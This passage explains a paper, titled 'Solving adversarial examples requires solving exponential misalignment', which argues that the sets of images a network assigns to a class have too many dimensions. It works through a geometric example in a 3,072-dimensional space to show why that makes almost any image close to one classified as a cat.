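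*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also uses geometry, but considers the whole set of images that a network places in a class. It proposes that these sets have far too many dimensions, and that removing adversarial examples may require reducing that number. Dimension matters because it affects how close a set is to a typical point. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a 10-dimensional flat set through the origin is almost as far from a typical random point as the origin is, while a 3,000-dimensional one is only about 15% as far away. If a network's "cat" images form a set like the second, almost any picture is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat, even though the set has no curvature.
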